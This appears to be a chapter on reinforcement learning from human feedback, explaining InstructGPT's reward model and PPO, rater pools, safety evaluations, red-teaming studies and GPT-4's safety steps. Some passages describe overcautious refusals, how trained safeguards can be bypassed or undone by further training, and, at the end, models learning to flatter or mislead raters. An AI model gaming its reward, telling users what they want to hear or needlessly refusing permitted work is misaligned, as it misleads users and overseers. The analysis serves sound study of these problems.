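For the second stage, a rater ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, with ties allowed. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because K answers contain K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Across 33,000 prompts, that makes roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped. Most of the ranked answers came from models trained only on demonstrations, and some from models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

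The reward model is a language model whose last layer produces a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. For one prompt x with K ranked answers, its loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In each pair, y_w is the answer the rater ranked higher and y_l is the one ranked lower. The expression under the sum is the Bradley-Terry formula from the 2017 experiment, with one score for each whole answer. The fraction in front divides by the number of pairs, so that a prompt with nine answers doesn't count six times as much as a prompt with four.

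Suppose a rater ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the reward model currently scores them 2, 1, 0.5 and −1.

| Pair | Gap in score | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| A over D | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| B over D | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

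The average loss is about 0.23, compared with 0.69 for a model that gave all four answers the same score. Over a third of the total comes from the pair B and C, whose scores are close, so training on this ranking would mostly push those two apart. If the rater had put C above B, the loss for that pair would be 0.97 and the average would rise to 0.31.

The researchers first tried shuffling all the pairs and treating each one as a separate example. The reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the particular training answers rather than what made them good. With nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, so a single pass through the data could amount to eight rounds of training on the same text. Training on all the pairs from one prompt in a single step solved the problem. It also took much less computation, because the model had to process each answer only once.

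All three sizes of InstructGPT trained against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted the rankings better, but its training was less stable and it would have required far more compute in the next stage. Finally, the researchers shifted the scores so that the raters' demonstrations averaged a score of zero.

### Stage three: proximal policy optimisation

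The third stage used no new human judgements. The model wrote answers to customers' prompts, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted it to score better with the reward model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed PPO at OpenAI and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. For InstructGPT, one round of it worked as follows:

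1. Sample. The model writes answers to 512 prompts, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. Score. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. Estimate the advantage. For every token, the program estimates how much better or worse the answer turned out than expected at that point.
4. Take a limited update. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, but only up to a limit.

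The program then discards the answers and starts again with the updated model. Training used 256,000 answers over 500 rounds, and each prompt appeared about eight times.

The third step needs another network, the value function, which reads an unfinished answer and predicts the reward still to come. If V(s_t) is its prediction before token t and r_t is any reward received at that token, the change in prospects is

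$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 0.4 for a half-written answer about ibuprofen, and 1.1 once the model has added the word "pharmacist". Leaving the KL penalty aside, δ is 0.7 for that token. At the last token, the reward model's actual score takes the place of a prediction. PPO's estimate of the advantage adds up the changes from token t onwards:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

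λ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much the later changes count. With λ at 0, the estimate relies entirely on the value function's next prediction. With λ at 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the reward actually received minus what the value function had predicted. This lets PPO spread a single score over several hundred tokens, though the quality of the result depends on the value function's predictions.

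The limit in the fourth step comes from a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\bigr)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest end of it. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective but raising it further gains nothing. For a token with a negative advantage, the gain stops at 0.08. The minimum makes the rule one-sided. If an update has accidentally pushed a good token down to 0.07, the formula uses the true ratio of 0.7, so training still has a reason to push it back up.

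The limit on updates is needed because the advantages describe the model that wrote the answers and become unreliable once the model has changed a lot. Schulman and colleagues measured the effect on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where random movement scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With clipping at 0.2, PPO averaged 0.82. With no limit, it averaged −0.39, mainly because the half-cheetah did much worse than with random movements. Clipping at 0.1 and 0.3 gave 0.76 and 0.70. Penalizing the size of each update instead of clipping gave 0.74 at best. The policies in these tests were networks with two layers of 64 units, and OpenAI used the same ε of 0.2 for a language model with 175 billion parameters.

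Clipping compares the model with its state at the start of the current round, whereas the KL penalty compares it with the model from the start of the whole stage. With clipping alone, the model could still change a lot over 500 small steps.

Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that PPO needs four models at once: the policy, a frozen copy of it for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value function. For the largest InstructGPT, the policy and its copy had 175 billion parameters each, and the reward model and value function had 6 billion each.

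### The alignment tax

Training on customers' prompts made the model worse at some other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, meaning a loss of ability from training a model to behave as people want. They worried that a large loss would give companies a reason to use models without such training. The results below are for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public tests, with a few solved examples in each prompt. The tests use different measures, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

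| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passages that require some reasoning) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

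The last column shows the remedy. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained the model to predict passages from GPT-3's original training data. The full objective for InstructGPT is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\log \pi(z)\bigr]$$

The first part is the penalised reward from the 2019 experiments, averaged over the model's answers y to customers' prompts x. The second part grows as the model gets better at predicting z, a passage of pretraining text. The weight γ is not the discount factor that usually has the same symbol. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote.

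The researchers also tried a seemingly simpler solution on the smallest model, a stronger KL penalty that measured the distance from GPT-3 itself. Even with β at 2, a hundred times the usual value, the scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty is calculated only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does nothing to preserve the model's behaviour on the huge range of other text found in pretraining passages.

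Even with this remedy, scores on DROP and translation stayed below GPT-3's. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the model trained only on demonstrations 15.8, and the final InstructGPT 15.2. Most of the loss appeared before any reinforcement learning, so the alignment tax comes partly from the demonstrations. When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on SQuAD and DROP slipped slightly below GPT-3's again. They also warn that pretraining text can bring back unwanted behavior along with useful abilities.

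### The raters

About 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. OpenAI chose them with a four-part test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers by quality, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own flags and rankings. They asked about cultural groups because the law did not allow them to hire by demographic criteria.

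In a voluntary survey that 19 raters answered, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90 per cent had a university degree.

Raters agreed with one another on 73 per cent of comparisons. A second group, hired from the same sources without the screening test, agreed 77 per cent of the time, so the test did not produce the agreement. Most comparisons had only one rater each, to save money, so the training data seldom shows whether a ranking reflects a widely shared view or one person's taste.

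The researchers tested whether the reward model had merely learned the habits of particular raters by dividing the raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of unfamiliar raters 69.6 per cent. These rates are close to how often two raters agree, which leaves little room for a better score. But the unfamiliar raters came from the same pool and had passed the same test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people with a different background, or choices on prompts where whole groups of people disagree.

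During InstructGPT's training, raters were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers explain that they cared most about these two, but training for them would have meant deciding which requests a model should refuse, and they left that for later.

### Whose preferences these were

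Ouyang and colleagues write that their model follows the preferences of a specific group of people, rather than "human values" more broadly. That group included the raters, the researchers and OpenAI's customers. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They had also picked raters who tended to agree with them, which must have strengthened their influence. Customers determined which tasks the model practised, and for most of the project they came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI's employees.

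None of these people necessarily represented the public that would later use the model or be affected by it. For example, a customer may want an app that keeps people on the screen longer than they would like. Raters couldn't see such purposes because they didn't know who had sent a prompt or where the answer would appear. Ouyang and colleagues state that they are "not claiming" that their raters, their customers or they themselves are the right source of preferences. They think no system can follow everyone's preferences at once. They suggest models that different groups could adjust to their own values, but add that such a model might still affect people outside the group that adjusted it.

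### How much better the answers were

The main test used prompts from customers whose data had not been included in training. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85 per cent of comparisons. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3, which works best when the prompt contains examples of what the user wants. To find good examples, two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3, then used the reward model to choose between their results. With the winning text in front of every prompt, GPT-3 did better, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time. The prompts could also have biased the comparison, because people had written them for an early version of InstructGPT, but the results were much the same on prompts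 that customers had written for GPT-3. The second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

InstructGPT still had weaknesses, including hedging when the answer was obvious. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging because raters were instructed to reward answers for admitting uncertainty.

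### What demonstrations added and what reinforcement learning added

Copying demonstrations accounted for a good part of the improvement. Raters preferred the model trained only on demonstrations to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had its best set of examples in its prompt. The choice of tasks seems to have mattered more than the number of examples. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn standard language tests into instructions. Both models did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations. The public collections consist largely of tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as classification, whereas most customers wanted open-ended writing or ideas.

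Reinforcement learning improved the model further. In 73 per cent of comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the model of the same size fine-tuned only on demonstrations, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

Not all of that gain can be credited to the algorithm, because the third stage also used far more human data. The demonstrations-only model had learned from 13,000 written answers, while the reward model had learned from rankings for another 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues did not test what would have happened if the raters had spent the same hours writing more demonstrations. The two models also differ in more than the third stage, because reinforcement learning started from a separate version that had gone through the demonstrations only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in.

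The added training took far less computing than pretraining. The researchers measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion calculations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60, or less than 2 per cent of the pretraining figure. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues from this that the added training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out.

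Some of InstructGPT's behaviour fits that explanation. The researchers asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, as if continuing a list of school exercises, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Very little of the fine-tuning data was in French, so InstructGPT must have learned French in pretraining and then learned in fine-tuning to treat the sentence as a request. But the researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the point and did not measure how often such requests succeed. InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

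### The InstructGPT that customers used

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API. According to a footnote in the announcement, these were updated versions, made with the same human data but a "slightly different" training method, a detail few people noticed. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, later pointed out that the models on sale, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, had not been through RLHF. Its author had spent months discussing the odd behaviour of text-davinci-002 as an effect of RLHF, and nobody had objected.

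OpenAI then published a description of its models. It had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on raters' demonstrations and on answers from its own models that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It used PPO only for the next version, text-davinci-003. The earlier method, used for text-davinci-002, relies on human judgements to select good answers for the model to copy, and needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project, said the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up its effects by copying their answers, but OpenAI did not say whether they had. Customers' experience with these early models is therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning does.

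### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT that November, it described the training in two paragraphs. It used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how people supplied the data, and started from a newer pretrained model in the GPT-3.5 series.

Trainers wrote the demonstrations as whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could use replies suggested by a model in writing their own. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue form. The suggestions presumably saved time, but they also mean that the demonstrations were not purely human work, and OpenAI did not say how much of the suggested text the trainers kept.

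To collect comparisons, OpenAI had trainers talk with the chatbot. It then picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them by quality. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used PPO to train the chatbot to score well on that model. It repeated this process several times so that later rankings could cover the behaviour of later versions, as the summarisation project had done with its batches.

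OpenAI noted that ChatGPT usually guessed what an unclear question meant when it should have asked. This may be because training ignored later turns in a conversation, although OpenAI did not offer that explanation. OpenAI said the chatbot was long-winded because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and that over-optimisation made the habit worse.

The ChatGPT announcement doesn't give the number of trainers, conversations, rankings or rounds, the size of the model, or the strength of the KL penalty. It also omits who the trainers were, what instructions they had, and whether OpenAI again mixed in pretraining text. It contains sample conversations but no measured comparison with InstructGPT. In one sample, a user asks about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer describes how excited he was, while ChatGPT's points out that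 he died in 1506 and then imagines the visit. OpenAI never published a comparable paper on ChatGPT, so outsiders who wanted to build something similar had to work from the InstructGPT paper. According to Lambert, the usual number of prompts soon grew to about 100,000 for the reward model and about as many again for reinforcement learning.

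## The safety gains claimed for human feedback, and the evidence

OpenAI presented InstructGPT as both safer and more useful than GPT-3, and developers have made similar claims for later chatbots. The evidence is uneven. Some of the safety gains came from a different stage of training than people tend to assume, and others appeared only when the prompt included instructions to behave that way.

### Invented facts

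Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of its answers on closed tasks, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. In these tasks, such as summarising an article or answering questions about a supplied passage, everything in the answer should come from the text. Raters marked whether each answer contained invented content.

Most of this drop in invented content came from training on human demonstrations, not from reinforcement learning. In the results that OpenAI published with its announcement, GPT-3 again invented content in 41 per cent of answers, the model trained only on demonstrations in 8 per cent, and InstructGPT in 17 per cent. (The 21 per cent in the paper pools models of different sizes.) The rate may have risen in the later stages of training because the demonstrations were short, which left little room for invention, or because the raters who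 ranked answers for the reward model put helpfulness first.

Reinforcement learning helped on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. With a simple question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the model trained only on demonstrations and 69 per cent for InstructGPT.

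The size of the gain depends heavily on the prompt, however. One version of the test told models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, which let them avoid falsehoods by not answering. With that prompt, the demonstrations-only model's answers were true 85 per cent of the time, but both true and informative only 21 per cent of the time. On the stricter measure, InstructGPT scored 32 per cent and GPT-3 24 per cent, a much smaller lead than before.

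InstructGPT could still answer a question with a false premise as if the premise were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it attributed several theories to "some experts". Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such questions.

### Toxic text on request

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a sentence from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts, and an automatic tool scored the continuation for rude or disrespectful language. They included more toxic openings than this test normally does. The prompt contained no further instruction, an instruction to be respectful or an instruction to be biased. These are the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, where lower is better:

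| Instruction | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

OpenAI claimed that InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. The average toxicity score fell by less, about 16 per cent, and a model trained only on demonstrations did almost as well. Without the instruction, there was no improvement. When told to be biased, InstructGPT had a toxicity score 40 per cent higher than GPT-3's, and the 6-billion-parameter version scored nearly twice as high as a GPT-3 model of the same size.

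All three rows fit the explanation that training made the model follow instructions more closely. This lowers toxicity when the user asks for polite text and raises it when the user asks for the opposite. GPT-3 hardly responded to the request for respect, since its score barely changed, whereas InstructGPT followed the prompt.

The same thing happened with a request for help stealing from a grocery store. GPT-3 produced four more questions, including one about getting away with murder, as if it were continuing a list. InstructGPT gave practical advice, so GPT-3's answer was less harmful, but only because it was useless. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that models trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse. The company also found no significant improvement in how often answers to customers' prompts contained sexual or violent content or encouraged abuse, although both models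 did this rarely.

Raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation but not in training, so any gain in harmlessness was largely a side effect. Ouyang and colleagues point out that whether a text is harmful depends on its use. For example, a company might legitimately want toxic examples to train a filter.

The results on bias were no better. The researchers used pairs of sentences designed to reveal stereotypes, and calculated how strongly each model preferred one sentence to the other. If the model gives the two sentences probabilities p and 1 − p, the measure is the entropy

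$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An even split between the two sentences gives 1, and a complete preference for either gives 0. On one collection, CrowS-Pairs, GPT-3 and InstructGPT both averaged 0.41, equivalent to a split of about 92 to 8. When instructed to be respectful, GPT-3 averaged 0.36 and InstructGPT 0.24, or about 96 to 4. By this measure, the instruction made InstructGPT more biased. But the measure ignores which sentence the model prefers, so a model that always rejected the stereotype would score as badly as one that always chose it. Ouyang and colleagues saw no clear pattern and thought InstructGPT had simply become more certain of its choices.

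### Training for harmlessness as well

Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, included harmlessness in the training itself. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked paid workers to chat with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and choose between two replies at every turn. In one task, workers asked for help with anything they liked and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, so that the reward model could learn to score it lower. The workers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

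The researchers let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, versus 77 per cent in OpenAI's summarisation project.

To measure the conflict between the two aims, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of the data, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. A reward model trained on only one kind scored far below 50 per cent on the other, which is worse than chance, because the rule it had learned was the wrong way round for the new task. If a user wants help planning a bank robbery, a model trained only on helpfulness scores a detailed plan highest and a refusal lowest.

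Mixing the data largely solved this, especially in large models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight as before, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones and can apply a different standard to each.

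Of the chatbots trained against these reward models, the one trained only for helpfulness was far easier to provoke into harmful responses than the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons favored doing what the user asked and included few cases, if any, in which refusing was better. The chatbot trained for both was still very helpful.

Getting this balance right took several attempts. Earlier versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame how they collected the data. A model can score very well on red-teaming prompts by learning to recognise them and writing "I can't answer that", which is much easier than learning to be helpful. The data also contained few really good responses to harmful requests, because workers always picked the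 more harmful reply to continue the conversation. The researchers wanted the model to explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, a skill they called "hostage negotiation". They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that others have workers pick the best reply instead.

Anthropic also retrained its models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, workers chatted with the latest chatbots, and the researchers trained a new reward model and new chatbots on all the data so far. In a controlled test with two datasets of equal size, workers preferred the chatbot trained partly on data from these later rounds. But the test measured only helpfulness, and the weekly rounds had added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming ones. Nearly all the harmlessness data came from a model that had not been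 trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model therefore had to score refusals unlike most of what workers had compared, much as in the Pong experiment of 2017. The chatbot's harmlessness scores did drift to the upper edge of the range in the data.

The evidence on honesty is mixed. Large models improved on TruthfulQA after the training, but workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. In one test, an assistant either admitted it couldn't explain American presidential elections or explained them fluently but gave the wrong number of electors. The reward model strongly preferred the fluent explanation. Bai and colleagues write that they don't expect human feedback to be the best approach to honesty. Training on such preferences can also lead a model to tell users what they want to hear.

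### What 324 attackers found

Anthropic's researchers then studied the attacks themselves. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attempts by 324 American workers to make a chatbot misbehave. The workers didn't know which of four types they were facing:

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt;
- a model with 14 example conversations that showed helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
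- a model that wrote 16 replies each time, from which a reward model selected the two least harmful;
- a model trained by RLHF against the same reward model.

Each type of model had versions with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The main claim was that larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other types showed no such improvement with size.

This claim rests on scores from the reward model, which rated every reply for harmlessness. The RLHF models had trained to raise exactly that score, so a high score partly measures how well the training met its own objective. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they expected this. The summarisation experiments had already shown that such scores can keep rising while human opinion of the output falls. The attackers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and these ratings showed no clear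 trend with size for any type of model.

The attackers rated the model that selected from 16 replies the hardest to provoke, though the researchers thought this was because it tended to be evasive. The 14 example conversations made no difference, which surprised the researchers because similar prompts had considerably reduced toxicity in their earlier tests on fixed lists of sentences. A low score on RealToxicityPrompts, one such list, is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand someone trying to make it misbehave.

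Human ratings of success have problems too. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and agreement among them and the original attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the five-point scale to success or failure raised this to 0.49. Some answers needed expert knowledge to judge. The researchers couldn't tell whether a worker who asked for instructions on making a weapon would recognise correct ones, so workers may have counted confident but wrong answers as successes. About 50 people produced some 80 per cent of the attacks, and the researchers found successful types of attack that are not in the data.

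### GPT-4 and the 82 per cent

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also claimed that GPT-4 followed the company's policies on sensitive requests, such as those about self-harm or medical advice, 29 per cent more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time, against 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5.

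The 82 per cent is a relative figure. A fall from 50 per cent to 9 and a fall from 5 per cent to 0.9 would both qualify. It also compares two models that had both learned from human feedback, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 with RLHF. It therefore measures everything OpenAI had improved since then, and much of that was not human feedback in the original sense:

- OpenAI removed some erotic text from the pretraining data.
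- More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, attacked the model, and their findings fed into its training.
- Raters tried to get round the intended behaviour, and OpenAI trained on their rankings of the results.
- OpenAI added machine-written demonstrations of refusals in the style it wanted.
- During reinforcement learning, GPT-4 itself judged some of the answers.

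OpenAI obtained those judgements through an early form of AI feedback. It gave a copy of GPT-4 a written rubric and had it sort each answer into a category, such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. OpenAI then rewarded refusals of prompts known to be harmful and answers to prompts known to be safe. It also had its models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that looked as similar as possible, to teach GPT-4 where the boundary lay.

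OpenAI added these steps because human feedback alone had not been enough. It said that RLHF made its models "significantly safer", but that they still gave harmful answers to some prompts and refused harmless ones. It attributed part of the problem to instructions that didn't tell raters clearly enough what to prefer. An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes because they were harmful. The later version warned about smoking and then suggested discount shops and duty-free sales.

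No published comparison shows how much each step contributed, but OpenAI does credit human feedback with improving GPT-4's factual accuracy on TruthfulQA. The pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and improved greatly after RLHF, although OpenAI hadn't checked whether any of the test questions were in the RLHF data. Before RLHF, GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions also closely matched how often they were right, but RLHF made the match much worse.

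### How later reports count refusals and errors

Because a model can avoid all harm by refusing everything, a useful measure has to count needless refusals as well. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) combines the two. If u is the share of cases in which the model avoids unsafe content and v the share in which it avoids refusing a harmless request, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2uv}{u+v}$$

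A model that refuses everything has u = 100 per cent and v = 0, and scores 0. A model trained only on helpful demonstrations had u = 71.1 and v = 97.3, and scored 82.1. This is lower than the simple average of 84.2 because the formula gives more weight to the weaker of the two results.

OpenAI's recent system cards, which describe a new model's training, tests and risks, take a broader approach. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "safe completions", answers that help as far as is safe instead of refusing outright. That section covers difficult prompts, users under 18 and tasks the model carries out as an agent. Separate sections cover attempts to bypass the model's training and deceptive behaviour by the model.

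For factual errors, both this card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) look at cases that users had flagged. This is a good way to check whether known failures have gone away, but users flag only the mistakes they notice. The results therefore aren't comparable with InstructGPT's 21 per cent, which came from raters who checked each answer against a text.

The cards group their results mainly by behaviour, so readers can see what the finished model does but not which part of the training is responsible. Crediting human feedback would require a second model that differed only in its use of that feedback. The InstructGPT paper came closer to such a test in 2022 than comparisons between successive products can, because it included a model trained on demonstrations alone.

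### Abilities that remain

The main objection to all these gains is that the training is shallow. It changes what a model usually does without removing what it can do, so people can bypass it with requests the training didn't prepare the model for, or undo it with further training.

Several results suggest that RLHF leaves a model's knowledge and abilities in place. GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. InstructGPT wrote toxic text more readily than GPT-3 when asked to. Of the steps OpenAI took with GPT-4, only filtering the training data was meant to keep the model from learning something, and OpenAI describes doing this only for erotic text and personal information.

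The KL penalty leads to the same conclusion. Under its formula, the ideal policy only makes the starting model's answers more or less likely, so any answer the starting model could write remains possible, though it may become extremely unlikely. With a penalty coefficient of 0.02, if one answer scores 0.5 below another, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of about 70 billion. But this applies only where the reward model gives the harmful answer a low score and the policy has learned to respond to that score, and an unusual request may meet neither condition.

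Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of the training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Their explanation assumes that training changes the model only slightly. For a small change of size δ, the reward rises in proportion to δ. The KL divergence rises in proportion to δ², because it is zero when the two models are identical and can't be negative, so it starts at a minimum. The increase in reward is therefore proportional to √KL. Selecting the best of several answers from the original model gives a similar curve. They conjecture that training in this range makes the model concentrate on some of its existing behaviours and doesn't teach it new skills.

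OpenAI reported in 2023 that people could still get GPT-4 to produce content that broke the company's rules, even after it had trained the model on attempts to do this. OpenAI had also developed and tested its safety measures mostly in English, so they were less certain to work in other languages.

Further training can reverse the effect because the same comparisons can train a model either towards or away from what raters prefer. When OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of the reward in 2019, its model learned to write the text that raters had liked least. Ganguli and colleagues recognised that their collection of attacks could help somebody train a more harmful model, but published it because they judged that it would do more good than harm.

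### What a change in usual behaviour is worth

Most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to make it misbehave, so reducing harm in ordinary use is a real gain. Someone who wants a report summarised benefits from a summary with fewer made-up claims, whether or not the model can still be made to invent things. Someone in distress likewise benefits from a careful answer. The 2022 and 2023 figures are mostly evidence of reduced harm in ordinary use.

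The same figures are much less reassuring about a determined attacker, who can keep trying. If 1 per cent of attempts succeed and each is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A low average rate is therefore not enough where a single success could do serious damage.

For this reason, developers add safeguards outside the model. When OpenAI released InstructGPT in 2022, it reviewed customers' applications before they launched, offered filters for unsafe text and monitored for misuse. With GPT-4, it again recommended monitoring, and a quick way to improve the model when new failures were found.

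Bai and colleagues tested a filter that detects unusual requests from the pattern of activity they cause inside the network. The filter was built using only ordinary requests for help. Given a random red-teaming request and a random ordinary one, it rated the red-teaming request as more unusual about 85 per cent of the time. With ten examples of harmful requests added, this rose to 94 per cent. Such a filter would still stop some ordinary users and miss some attackers, but it doesn't depend on the chatbot's training to refuse.

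By 2026, OpenAI was including this combination in descriptions of its models. The safeguards section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers safety training alongside resistance to bypassing and protections that operate while the model is in use. Mowshowitz (2026) follows this section in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card.

Monitoring and outside filters work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. If the developer releases the model for download, users can leave out the filters, nobody monitors what they do, and they can train the model further. The only protection that comes with the download is what training changed inside the model, so the objection about shallow training matters most for these models.

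## Models that learn to please or mislead their raters

Raters can easily tell whether a chatbot has refused to help with a robbery. They find it harder to notice a plausible mistake or to mark down an answer for being too agreeable. RLHF rewards human approval, so training strengthens whatever raters score highly. That includes correct and useful answers, but also flattery, extra length, a confident tone and errors that nobody spots. A model can therefore learn to mislead raters without intending to deceive them.

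Suppose a patient writes, "Ibuprofen is fine with my blood-pressure tablets, isn't it?" and the chatbot agrees. Training could have encouraged that answer in three ways. The raters may share a bias, such as liking answers that agree with the user, and choose reassurance over a correction they know to be right. They may be unable to check the answer because they know nothing about the drugs or have only two minutes to decide. Or they may choose well, but the reward model predicts their choices poorly, for example because it has learned to give longer answers higher scores.

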